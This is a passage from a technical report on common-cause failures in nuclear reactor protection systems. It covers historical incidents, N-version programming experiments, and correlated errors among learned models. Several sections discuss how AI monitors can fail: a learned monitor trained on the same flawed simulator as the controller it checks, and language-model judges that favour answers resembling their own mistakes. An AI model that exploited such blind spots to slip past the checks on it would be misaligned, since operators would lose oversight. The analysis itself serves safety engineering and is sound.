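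Manual shutdown worked because the operators' switch also energised a shunt trip coil, a separate device in each breaker that opens it when current is applied. The automatic signal was not connected to that coil. *Generic Implications of ATWS Events at the Salem Nuclear Plant* records that the NRC later required plants built by Westinghouse and by Babcock & Wilcox to add this connection, and all plants to test their diverse trip features independently. NRC analysts estimated that, given the failed breakers, the combined probability of core damage in the two events was about 1 in 200. Their model included a 1 in 10 chance that operators would fail to trip the reactor by hand.

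### Load sequencers at Turkey Point, 1994

Two reactors at Turkey Point in Florida each had two load sequencers, which start emergency pumps and fans in a timed order after an accident. All four sequencers used the same program logic and contained the same software defect, according to the owner's report to the regulator, the NRC (*Part 21 Report*, 1995).

Each sequencer tested itself continuously in a 16-hour cycle of roughly hourly steps. During some steps, an inhibit signal kept the test from starting real pumps. A genuine emergency signal was supposed to stop the test and clear the inhibit. But in five of the sixteen steps, a genuine signal that arrived 15 seconds or more after the step began could keep the inhibit in place, and the equipment would not start. The defect was discovered on 3 November 1994, when a sequencer at Unit 3 failed to start an emergency injection pump during a test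 of Unit 4.

The designer and the independent verifier had both missed the interaction between the test logic and the emergency logic. The testers had not tried a genuine signal in every step. During an earlier unneeded actuation, another injection pump had failed to start, and staff had blamed an intermittent fault they could not reproduce. Once they knew about the defect, they could reproduce that failure at will on a simulator. NRC inspectors judged that the plant had responded too narrowly to a notice about a sequencer self-test problem elsewhere.

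Each of the four sequencers was unavailable for about five hours in every sixteen, but not necessarily at the same time as the others. If their test cycles were aligned, all four would have been unavailable together 31 per cent of the time. If the cycles started at unrelated times, the expected figure would be (5/16)⁴, or about 1 per cent. The same defect could produce either result because its trigger depended on each sequencer's position in its own cycle. The owner cautiously assumed aligned cycles and estimated that the defect raised the frequency of core damage by about 2 in a million per year, or 3.2 per cent.

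While preparing the repair, engineers found another fault, this one triggered by plant conditions. According to the owner's July 1995 supplement, also an NRC *Part 21 Report* (1995), if an emergency signal arrived between 15.5 and 16 seconds after a loss of outside power, the sequencer would send certain breakers open and close commands at the same time. The breakers would stay open, leaving some safety equipment without power. If both reactors lost outside power and the emergency signals arrived in that half-second, all four sequencers could fail together. Random testing would be unlikely to hit such a narrow window.

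The first defect did not affect accidents that included a loss of outside power, and it disappeared when staff switched off the self-test. Operators could also start the equipment by hand. Six crews practised this on a simulator, and in the scenarios where the defect mattered, the slowest took 3 minutes 15 seconds. The owner calculated that operators would have about four minutes after the worst pipe break. No real accident had required the pumps while the defect was present.

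### Power supplies at Forsmark and a network at Browns Ferry, 2006

Forsmark 1 in Sweden had four separate trains of emergency power, each with a diesel generator and a battery-backed supply. On 25 July 2006, a short circuit in the switchyard sent a large voltage disturbance into the plant. Two battery-backed supplies failed. After the plant lost outside power, all four diesels started, but two stopped because they depended on the failed supplies. The control room also lost some of its instruments.

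The trains shared a design and a connection to the disturbed grid. In each battery-backed supply, a rectifier turns alternating current into direct current, and an inverter turns it back again. According to the European Nuclear Society, in two of the four units the inverter's protection disconnected the inverter before the rectifier's protection acted. The battery could then no longer supply the equipment beyond the inverter. Reviewers at the Swedish university KTH wrote in *Statement of opinion of the final report by AEG Power supply systems* (2006) that the manufacturer's investigation did not fully explain why two units had failed to ride through the disturbance.

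This was an electrical failure, not a software one. The other two trains kept working, the core had enough cooling throughout, and operators reconnected outside power to the two dead trains by hand after 22 minutes. SKI and SSI classed the event as a common-cause failure that the plant's safety analysis had not considered. Forsmark 2 had the same design. Oskarshamn 1 had a similar one, and its owner shut the reactor down and rebuilt its power supply before restarting it the following January. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Defence in Depth of Electrical Systems*, most existing plants have a related weakness, because all their safety systems use the same preferred power supply and a surge in it could reach them all.

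Less than a month later, on 19 August, Browns Ferry 3 in Alabama lost both of the recirculation pumps that drive water through the core. In a boiling-water reactor, where water boils in the core itself, this leaves high power with low flow, which can make conditions in the core unstable. The operators shut the reactor down by hand, as their procedures required. The NRC's *Information Notice 2007-15* (2007) explains that the digital controllers of both pumps had stopped responding, and that a controller for a water-treatment system had failed at the same time.

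All three controllers used one plant network. On a basic network like this, every device has to read every broadcast message, even those meant for other devices, and heavy traffic can make a device lock up. Tests at the plant confirmed that the network could carry enough traffic to disable the pump controllers. Nobody established where the traffic came from. The water-treatment controller may have caused it, although its manufacturer thought the traffic had probably disabled that controller too.

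Browns Ferry was therefore a digital common-cause failure, though not simply the same coding error in every copy. The shared network carried the disturbance, and the controllers could not tolerate it. In a letter to Congress, the NRC (2007) confirmed that all safety-related systems had worked as designed and ruled out a cyber attack because the control network had no connection to networks outside the plant. The owner disconnected the pump controllers before restarting and developed firewalls to limit the traffic that could reach them.

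### When equipment acts without a demand

A shared fault can also make equipment operate when it isn't needed (spurious actuation). Voting blocks a false signal from one channel, but not one that several channels share. If each of four channels has a 1 in 1,000 chance of signalling falsely in some period, independent errors produce two false signals about 6 times in a million. If 5 per cent of the errors are shared, the figure rises to about 55 in a million.

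An unnecessary reactor trip usually costs money and puts some strain on the plant. Other unwanted actions are more dangerous, such as opening a relief valve or closing the valves that feed the steam generators. The Davis-Besse logic closed such feed valves when an operator pressed the wrong buttons. In December 2006, while operators were shutting down Forsmark 1, the system controlling the main recirculation pumps malfunctioned and raised the flow to the full-power rate. In a boiling-water reactor, faster flow sweeps steam bubbles out of the core, and the water that replaces them speeds up the chain reaction, so reactor power surged. SKI and SSI do not give the cause, but a software fault in such a system could have the same effect.

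When a fault disables a safety function, the NRC's reviewers consider it together with normal operation or with another event that the plant has to handle. When a fault makes equipment act, they treat that action as the start of an event. Digital upgrades can make this second kind of failure worse by bringing functions from separate cabinets into one controller, which could then operate several pumps and valves at once in a combination that the original accident analysis did not include.

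In *Treatment of Spurious Actuations in Branch Technical Position 7-19*, Burzynski (2020) argued that an earlier draft of the NRC's guidance lacked a clear legal basis for requiring operators to analyse software faults in control equipment with no direct connection to safety equipment. He did not dispute that such faults could occur, but he pointed out that analysts had an established method for studying the loss of a protection system and no comparable one for spurious actions.

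If a controller operates 20 devices, each of which may or may not act wrongly, more than a million combinations are possible. Analysts have no method for deciding which of these a single fault could plausibly cause. Designers can reduce the number of combinations by dividing the devices among several controllers, but one defect may still affect all the controllers if they run the same software.

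## Does writing the software twice make the versions independent?

When every channel runs the same program, one mistake can disable them all. One remedy is to have separate teams write different programs from the same specification, so that one team's mistake does not appear in another's code. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed this approach, called N-version programming, in 1978. Experiments have found that several versions usually do better than one, but that they fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. Even teams that never communicate tend to find the same parts of the problem hard.

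### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the idea statistically in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students wrote nine programs at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. All worked from the same specification for a small missile-defence program, which takes a set of radar points, checks fifteen mostly geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other.

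Each version had to pass 200 random test cases before it entered the experiment. The cases were different for each version, because using the same cases for all of them might have filtered out the faults they shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a well-tested reference program. A version failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 output values was wrong.

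The programs were good individually. Six never failed, and the average version failed on about 700 of the million inputs. If the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a Shape of Code blog post on the experiment and its successors. This actually happened 1,255 times, and eight versions failed together on two of the inputs.

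Chance cannot explain the difference. For rare events like these, the standard deviation of the count is about the square root of its expected value, so the standard deviation here is about 11. The observed count was therefore about 100 standard deviations above the prediction, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 per cent confidence level.

Distance between the teams did not prevent joint failures. One Virginia version failed 2,297 times and one Irvine version failed 936 times. If their failures were independent, they would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times. Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in all, and about half of them involved two or more programs. In one case, programmers had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They remembered that the angle between the points can be zero but forgot that it can also be 180 degrees.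 One version with this fault failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

### The critics and the reply

Avizienis, then a professor at UCLA, and three of his former students criticized the experiment for several years. Knight and Leveson quoted the criticisms and answered them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

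The critics called Knight and Leveson's experiment casual classroom programming on a small problem, with too little testing. They argued that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults before anyone accepted the programs. Knight and Leveson pointed out that the UCLA experiments had also used students and small programs. Only one UCLA experiment had a published failure rate for single versions, and its average version failed on 27 per cent of its test cases, compared with 0.07 per cent in Knight and Leveson's experiment. They acknowledged that the UCLA cases may have been unusually difficult.

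A more serious objection came from a later UCLA study, in which six teams wrote a flight control program in six languages. Among 82 faults removed before acceptance, the researchers found only one identical pair. Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults was the wrong measure, because faults that look unrelated in the code can still make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA researchers had not tested whether failures were independent. They had also given the teams a 64-page specification that prescribed many of the algorithms, which left little room for the programs to differ.

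Mark Joseph, one of the former students, objected to counting every simultaneous failure as a failure of the whole system, since a voter can detect when wrong answers differ. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer when one is needed has also failed. The objection is even weaker for a reactor trip. Each channel either signals a trip or does not, so two channels that miss the same trip give the same wrong answer.

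The best reply to the critics was a second experiment, in which NASA and four universities produced 20 versions of another program by a method close to UCLA's. They published the work as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. According to Knight and Leveson, the team included one of the critics, John Kelly, and reached the same conclusion as they had. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had studied. They argued that nobody should calculate the reliability of a critical system by assuming that the versions are independent, but they did not consider N-version programming useless.

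### The same experiment with AI programmers

Writing many versions used to be expensive, but AI coding agents, which write and test programs on their own, have made it cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with the original specification. They used 23 AI models in five agent tools and asked each for one version in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance test and were then tested on a million random inputs.

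Twenty-seven of these versions never failed, but the others tended to fail together. Two or more versions failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Most of the faulty versions contained the same geometric mistake. The specification required them to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three points. When the points form a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them.

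Changing the programming language did little to prevent versions from failing on the same inputs. Ron and colleagues compared 146 pairs of versions written in different languages, where both versions had failed at least once. In 81 of those pairs, the two versions had failed on exactly the same inputs. The programs were ordinary code written by AI, so the result does not settle whether learned models running in a plant would share errors.

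Shared mistakes also make a common testing shortcut less reliable. Checking a complicated program's output by hand is slow, so developers sometimes run two versions on the same inputs and assume the answer is right when the versions agree. If both versions contain the same mistake, they can agree on a wrong answer and the test will pass.

### Why hard inputs cause joint failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already given a mathematical reason to expect such results. Their model starts from all the programs that programmers might write for a given specification. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a version drawn at random from these programs fails on input *x*. This probability is near zero for easy inputs and higher for hard ones.

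Suppose that two teams have no contact at all. On any particular input *x*, each version fails with probability θ(*x*), and the failure of one does not affect the other. The chance that both fail is therefore θ(*x*)². But nobody knows which demand a plant will face next, so the useful figure is the average over all demands, weighted by how often each occurs. If E stands for that average, one version fails with probability E[θ] and both fail with probability E[θ²]. The variance of θ measures how much the difficulty differs between demands, and it equals E[θ²] − E[θ]². Rearranging gives

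P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E[θ]² is the figure independence predicts. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every demand is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee thought equal difficulty unlikely in most applications, since programs usually handle most inputs correctly and have trouble with a few.

Suppose that 1 per cent of demands are hard, with θ = 0.1, and that no version ever fails on the rest. Then:

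- One version fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1, or 10⁻³.
- Independence predicts that two versions both fail with probability (10⁻³)², or 10⁻⁶.
- In fact both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.1², or 10⁻⁴.

The pair is a hundred times more likely to fail than it would be if the versions failed independently, because a demand that makes one version fail is hard, so the other version is more likely to fail on it too.

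The table compares three ways a version could have the same pfd of 10⁻³. In each case, any one version can trip the reactor, so the system fails only if every version fails.

| Versions | All demands equally hard | 1% of demands hard, θ = 0.1 | 0.1% of demands defeat every version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ |

A second version can bring anything from a thousandfold improvement to none, depending on how the difficulty is spread across demands. Measuring the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a single version does not reveal that spread.

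Majority voting loses much of its benefit for the same reason. Eckhardt and Lee calculated the effect for a hypothetical but plausible distribution of difficulty across inputs, in which the average version failed on two inputs in 10,000. Voting among five versions reduced failures by a factor of about 100, whereas independence predicted a factor of more than 100,000. Getting below one failure in a billion would have taken 17 versions, instead of the five needed if failures were independent. On any input that more than half of all possible programs get wrong, voting makes failure more likely than using a single version, because the majority will probably be wrong.

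The reasoning also applies to hardware. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) describes a similar model by Hughes, in which harsh operating conditions take the place of hard inputs. If one of two similar emergency cooling pumps fails to start, the conditions are probably bad for pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail too.

Nobody can use the Eckhardt–Lee formula to calculate the reliability of a real pair of programs. Estimating θ for even one input would take many separately written versions, and a plant has two or three at most. The result is also an average over all the pairs that teams might have produced, so a particular pair may have anywhere from none to all of its failures in common.

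### What a second version is worth

Extra versions still help when their failures are dependent, but less than they would if the failures were independent. In the 1986 experiment, a single version failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average. A majority vote among three versions failed on about 40, according to the figures in the Knight and Leveson reply. If failures had been independent, the individual versions' failure counts imply that the vote would have failed on about one input in a million on average. Voting cut the failure rate by a factor of about 17, while a designer who assumed independence would have expected a factor of several hundred.

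Voting produced a smaller average gain with programs written by coding agents. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three and found that voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. It was most useful against unusually bad programs. The worst single version failed 10,469 times, but no group of three failed more than 419 times.

Average results may not hold for the particular system a plant relies on. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that some groups of three versions in the 1986 experiment were considerably less reliable than some single versions. They also describe an experiment in which professional programmers worked to commercial standards and a backup version masked about 70 per cent of the main version's failures.

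It is harder to say whether a second version is the best use of the money. Testing one program for longer brings smaller and smaller improvements, so at some point a second program may become the cheaper way to gain reliability. But keeping the versions separate can make mistakes in the requirements harder to catch. Airbus used diverse software in the flight controls of its A320 family, while Boeing decided against it for the 777 because separation would have restricted the communication between software engineers and system engineers that Boeing relied on to catch such mistakes.

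### Different methods, different difficulties

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both teams draw from the same population of possible programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered teams that deliberately use different methods. A method here means everything that shapes the program, such as the algorithm, the tools and the way of testing. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A(*x*) or θ_B(*x*), because an input that is hard under one method may be easy under another. The probability that both versions fail becomes

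P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if demands that are hard for method A also tend to be hard for method B. It is zero if the two difficulties are unrelated on average, and negative if A's hard demands tend to be easy for B. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so the pair can perform as well as the independent calculation predicts, or better.

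If each method in the example has its own 1 per cent of hard demands, with θ = 0.1, each version still has a pfd of 10⁻³. If the same demands are hard for both, the pair fails with probability 10⁻⁴, as before. If only a tenth of A's hard demands are also hard for B, that probability falls to 10⁻⁵. If only a hundredth are, the covariance is zero and the probability is 10⁻⁶. If none are, the two versions never fail on the same demand.

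Separating the teams does not by itself reduce this overlap, because two groups with the same training, textbooks and algorithms have much the same difficulty function. Littlewood and colleagues regard the Eckhardt–Lee result as the pessimistic extreme, which applies only if the two difficulty functions are identical. Any real difference between equally good methods should improve the average result.

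"Equally good" is an important condition. Suppose a manager replaces one of the two versions in the example with a program written by a poor method that fails on 20 per cent of demands, spread evenly. Its failures are unrelated to those of the other version, but the pair fails with probability 10⁻³ × 0.2, or 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is twice the probability for two versions written by the better method.

Negative covariance is also possible in theory but hard to find in practice. Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive correlation from the data of the 1986 experiment. They did find a negative correlation in an experiment where researchers had planted errors, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived. Establishing the negative correlation required 13 programs written by one method and 29 by the other, far more than any plant will ever have.

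Designers therefore have to use engineering knowledge to judge which differences between the programs are likely to make them fail on different demands. The coding-agent experiment suggests that using different programming languages helps little, since the geometry was equally hard in all three. It is better to have the second program do a different calculation, using different measurements.

### Six kinds of diversity and one reactor trip

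NUREG/CR-6303, the NRC's 1994 method for checking digital protection systems, sorts diversity into six kinds. The table applies them to a reactor trip that two channels can trigger. One channel measures neutron flux, which shows how fast the chain reaction is running, and the other measures coolant pressure.

| Kind of diversity | What differs | Example for the two trip channels |
| --- | --- | --- |
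| Design | The technology or approach | A computer judges the flux, and analogue circuits judge the pressure |
| Equipment | The manufacturer or type of hardware | Two companies supply the electronics |
| Functional | The physical action | One channel drops control rods, and the other injects a neutron-absorbing liquid |
| Human | The people who design, build and maintain | Separate teams with separate managers |
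| Signal | The quantity measured | Neutron flux and coolant pressure |
| Software | The program and its algorithms | Two programs with different logic |

Measuring both flux and pressure gives the channels signal diversity, but they have the other five kinds of diversity only if the designers add them. Some British authors would call the use of different measurements functional diversity.

If control rods move out of the core by mistake, the chain reaction speeds up and the neutron flux rises almost at once. The extra power then heats the coolant, which expands and raises the pressure. Both measurements can reveal the problem, but pressure responds later and may cross its limit too late if the rods move fast. The program that monitors flux has to handle detector signals that range from very low to full power, while the one that monitors pressure has to follow a slower change. Their programmers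 will probably find different demands hard, and the Littlewood–Miller model predicts fewer joint failures under that condition.

In the 1985 loss of feedwater at Davis-Besse, by contrast, reactor power had already fallen to about 80 per cent when the high-pressure trip stopped the reactor. A high-flux trip would not have activated, even with perfect software, so it cannot back up a high-pressure trip for that kind of demand.

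Such gaps can dominate the result. Suppose that the pressure channel can detect every demand and has a pfd of 10⁻³, while the flux channel can detect only 90 per cent of demands and has the same pfd on those. If their failures on the detectable demands are independent, both channels fail with probability

0.9 × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ + 0.1 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁴

Nearly all of this comes from the 10 per cent of demands that the flux channel cannot detect. Rewriting its software would not help. The designers would need a third measurement that responds to a loss of feedwater, such as the water level in the steam generators.

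Shared equipment can also cancel the benefit of diverse signals, for example if one processor runs both programs or both channels send commands to the same pair of trip breakers, as at Salem.

NUREG/CR-6303 describes a method for finding such weaknesses. According to the NRC, analysts assume that a common failure has occurred somewhere in the digital protection system and work out which parts of the design need more protection. In the trip example, they would assume that the flux program had failed and then check, for each event, whether the pressure trip acts in time.

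A later report, NUREG/CR-7007 (2010), helps designers choose a remedy once such an analysis has found a gap. It groups the choices into three main strategies, which differ in how far apart the two systems are:

- **Different technologies**, such as a digital system with an analogue backup, much as at Sizewell B.
- **Different approaches within one technology**, such as a microprocessor that runs a program and a chip whose circuits engineers have configured to do the same job.
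- **Different architectures within one approach**, such as two microprocessors of unlike design.

The more alike the two systems are, the more the designers have to add other kinds of diversity. An analogue pressure trip runs no software, so it cannot share a software mistake with a digital flux trip. Two microprocessors can share such a mistake, so they depend more heavily on separate algorithms, teams and measurements.

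NUREG/CR-7007 also gives a method for scoring the diversity of a design. The NRC warns its reviewers that nobody has benchmarked this score and that it should not be the sole basis for accepting a system. A score that records different manufacturers, languages and teams for two channels cannot give the covariance between their failures. In the coding-agent experiment, some pairs of programs with different tools, models and languages failed on exactly the same inputs.

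## Do learned models fail together?

In the coding-agent experiment, AI wrote ordinary programs, whose rules an engineer can read. A learned model has no such rules, and two teams working independently may still train their models on the same data. Experiments on text, images and sensor readings have found that separately built models fail on the same inputs more often than they would if their failures were independent. The overlap is probably worst in rare plant conditions, where training data is scarce and the plant most needs protection.

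### What training changes

A conventional trip program starts from a specification, such as a pressure limit and the action to take when the pressure crosses it, and reviewers can check the program against that specification. Developers of a learned model usually have no complete specification. They collect examples, and a training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the output matches the examples closely enough. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for ONR, gives the lack of a complete specification as one reason why testing is limited. An error in the examples becomes part of the model's behaviour, and reviewers cannot find it by reading the code.

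The training examples also set the model's operating domain, the range of conditions for which its developers trained and tested it. *AI Enabled Neutron Flux Measurement and Virtual Calibration in Boiling Water Reactors* (2024) describes models that estimate the readings of neutron detectors inside a reactor core, using four fuel cycles of training data from a working plant. Their uncertainty was less than half that of the commercial core simulator. But a new fuel design, or a different way of controlling the chain reaction, could shift the data enough to make the models much less accurate. If all four protection channels used such models, a single refuelling could take them all outside their operating domain at the same time.

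Repairing a learned model also differs from repairing conventional software. A programmer who corrects a number-storage mistake changes a few lines, and reviewers can trace which functions use them. Retraining can change every parameter at once, so a model retrained to recognise one kind of pipe break may respond differently to a loss of feedwater that it used to handle correctly. For models that keep learning in service, Adelard considers that an operator would have to show that every possible change in behaviour is safe, which is probably infeasible in most cases. It therefore mostly assumes models that stop learning before installation.

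### What two models can have in common

| Shared element | How both models can come to fail |
| --- | --- |
| Training data | A wrong label or a missing kind of accident affects both |
| Plant simulator | Both reproduce the simulator's physics, including its mistakes |
| Pretrained base model | Two teams adapt the same general model, and its weaknesses survive in both versions |
| Architecture | Both networks have the same structure and may smooth over the same sudden change |
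| Training objective | Both teams reward average accuracy, so rare accidents hardly count |
| Update | The same new data, or the same retrained model, reaches both at once |

Separately developed models can fail together if their training objectives give little weight to rare accidents. If one training example in 10,000 shows a particular accident, a model that gets every such example wrong loses only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. Two teams could each report 99.9 per cent accuracy for models that both miss that accident.

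Buying from two suppliers does not rule out any row of the table. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which examines AI systems that write, defend and test software, calls suppliers' names weak evidence of independence. Suppliers train on overlapping public data, adapt shared base models and use shared tests. Reactor models could also come to share a base model. Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, adapted one small language model, a program first trained to produce text, to two reactor simulators.

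### A controller and its monitor

Real plants produce very little accident data, so developers depend on simulators. Lee and colleagues trained their model to choose control-rod movements that would bring a reactor to a target power. As they increased the training set from 1,000 simulated examples to 100,000, the share of runs that ended within 1 per cent of the target rose from 6 to 92 per cent. They used the same simulator to generate the examples and to test the model. They say their results do not cover abnormal operation or faulty sensors, and they propose the model only as one part of a plant with other defences.

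A simulator is never an exact copy of a plant. *CTF4Nuclear* (2026), which proposes common tests for machine learning in nuclear engineering, notes that simplifying assumptions in physical models inevitably cause discrepancies with real measurements. An invented example shows how one discrepancy could defeat two layers. It involves a learned controller, a monitor (a separate device or program that watches an AI component and intervenes when a limit is crossed) and the pressuriser (a tank partly full of water that keeps the coolant system under pressure).

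1. A simulator wrongly predicts that the water level in the pressuriser falls whenever the coolant system leaks.
2. One team uses the simulator to train a controller that sets the flow of emergency cooling water. Another team uses it to train a monitor that should block unsafe commands.
3. Both models come to treat a high pressuriser level as a sign that water covers the core.
4. In the real plant, a relief valve on top of the pressuriser sticks open. Steam forms in the coolant system and pushes water up into the pressuriser, so the level rises while the core loses water.
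5. The controller reduces the emergency flow. The monitor calculates that the core is covered and does not intervene.

The operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake in 1979, when they cut back the emergency cooling because the pressuriser level was high.

Suppose that two models each fail on one simulated demand in 1,000, independently, so that both fail on one in a million. If the simulator is wrong about one real demand in 10,000, and both models fail on all of those, they fail together on about one real demand in 10,000, a hundred times more often than the tests indicate. More simulated tests would only make the engineers more confident in the wrong number, because the simulator also determines which answers count as correct.

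### Why shared errors gather in rare conditions

Eckhardt and Lee's argument about hard inputs applies to learned models too. With these models, researchers can measure how hard a single input is, because retraining a network costs much less than hiring another team of programmers. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 60,000 runs of one training procedure for image classifiers. Of the resulting networks, 64 per cent misclassified one image and 39 per cent misclassified another. Two networks picked at random would both misclassify the harder image about 41 per cent of the time.

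An input is likely to be hard for a model that reads plant sensors if the training data contained little like it. Jeong, Khanal and colleagues tested this on simulated reactor data in *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026). They trained a network to imitate MAAP, a code that simulates severe accidents, by predicting pressures, temperatures and water levels over 72 hours. They used 11,000 simulated accidents at a Korean design of reactor, all starting with the loss of the water that cools the plant's equipment. They kept 1,100 for testing, and counted a prediction as a failure if its error was larger than the error from always predicting each quantity's average.

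Four copies of the network, trained from different random starting points, failed on 35, 53, 30 and 51 of the 1,100 accidents. In a version trained by a simpler method, the accidents it failed on were mostly far from the training data, at an average statistical distance of 3.73, compared with 2.38 for those it predicted well. That version also tended to underestimate escalating quantities, which is the dangerous direction for an error.

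The four totals do not show whether all four copies failed on the same accidents. If failures were independent, the copies with 35 and 53 failures would have fewer than two in common. A larger overlap seems likely, because all four copies were trained on the same data, with the same gaps. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) offers a speculative explanation from work on images. When networks lack similar training examples, they may fall back on incidental patterns such as colour or texture, which they have all learned from the same data.

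Protection systems face a larger share of unusual conditions than control systems do, because the control system handles many of the ordinary disturbances first. Suppose that a model fails in one in 10,000 familiar conditions and three in ten unfamiliar ones, and that two such models fail independently within each group of conditions. The table compares ordinary operation, where 0.1 per cent of conditions are unfamiliar, with demands on the protection system, where 20 per cent are unfamiliar.

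| | Ordinary operation | Demands on protection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One model fails | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.06 |
| Both fail, if independence held overall | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0036 |
| Both fail, given the unfamiliar conditions | 9 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.018 |

A good record in ordinary operation would make one model look 150 times more reliable than it is when the plant needs protection. The second model reduces failures at those times by a factor of only about three.

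### Evidence from language models

In the 2010s, researchers found that an image altered slightly to make one neural network misclassify it often made other networks misclassify it too, including some with different architectures. Later studies looked for shared mistakes on ordinary questions, without deliberate attacks.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares multiple-choice answers from 71 language models on 14,042 questions and from 349 models on 12,032 others. In the smaller group of models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choices among the wrong options. In the larger group, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models,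 even after the researchers allowed for those similarities. Two models from different companies gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public statement connecting them.

These percentages cannot be used directly in a reactor calculation. Two trip channels that miss the same shutdown always agree, so the calculation needs to include how often both fail on the same demand. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) used a measure closer to this. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions by chance, so the measure counts only agreement beyond that level. When each of 130 language models was compared with models of similar accuracy from other developers, mistakes were more similar among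 the more accurate models.

Goel and colleagues found that question difficulty explained little of this trend, so it is unlikely to be the whole cause. They also found signs that changing the architecture may not be enough to make models differ. Their study does not establish what causes the trend.

Two models can make more similar mistakes and still fail together less often if each is more accurate. If two models each have a pfd of 10⁻², and one fails in a fifth of the cases where the other does, they fail together with probability 2 × 10⁻³. If two better models each have a pfd of 10⁻³, and one fails in three fifths of the cases where the other does, they fail together with probability 6 × 10⁻⁴. The better pair is safer overall, but adding its second model reduces failures by a factor of less than two, compared with a factor of five for the weaker pair.

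Goel and colleagues also had nine language models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A learned monitor that checks a learned controller has a similar job.

Voting does not correct errors that most of the models share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3 per cent of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. At least one model chose the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions, but when models were wrong they usually chose the same wrong option, and that option won the vote. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Among human forecasters,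 the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3.

A different model is still a better check than another run of the same one. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) tested models that list the objects in an image. A model that missed an object or invented one tended to make the same error on repeated attempts. A different model tended to make only some of the same errors, so it gave a better warning of them.

### From language models to plant sensors

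Language models differ from a small network that reads twenty plant signals. Developers train language models on much the same public text, while a reactor owner could commission separate data for each layer. Multiple-choice questions also often include a tempting wrong answer, which has no obvious equivalent in a set of pressure readings. Figures such as 60 per cent or 0.77 therefore do not estimate beta, the shared fraction, for a reactor.

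Other differences could make the problem worse in a plant. Accident data comes from a small number of simulation codes, so two reactor models may share more training data than two language models do. Engineers also don't have thousands of real accidents to test the models against and find their errors.

Closer evidence comes from *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026), which tested ten kinds of model on hyperspectral data. The models had to classify each point in a scene from measurements of its light at many wavelengths. The average overlap between two models' errors was 47 per cent, and 54 per cent among the four strongest. Seven or more models failed on 30 per cent of the points that at least one got wrong. In one run, all ten failed on the same 1,779 points, nearly all from two classes. Many points were misclassified by only one or two models and few by exactly six, but the number rose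 again at nine and ten. The data therefore contained a group of inputs that were hard for almost every architecture, much like the demands on which every version fails in the calculations for ordinary software.

The result shows that models using sensor data can make the same errors even when their architectures differ widely. But the models all had the same sensor and training data, and none was deciding whether to shut down a reactor. None of these experiments measured how often two separately trained protection models would miss the same trip. Until someone measures this, there is no good basis for assuming in a safety case (the documented argument that a plant is safe enough) that such shared misses are rare.

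### Retraining and one model across a fleet

CNSC, ONR and NRC count retraining among the advantages of AI because it lets a model learn quickly from experience. But retraining can spread a mistake just as quickly. Suppose technicians calibrate a pressure sensor wrongly and it reads 3 per cent low for a year. If the owner adds that year's data to the training set for both the controller and the monitor, both models will treat the low readings as normal, even if they were quite different before the update.

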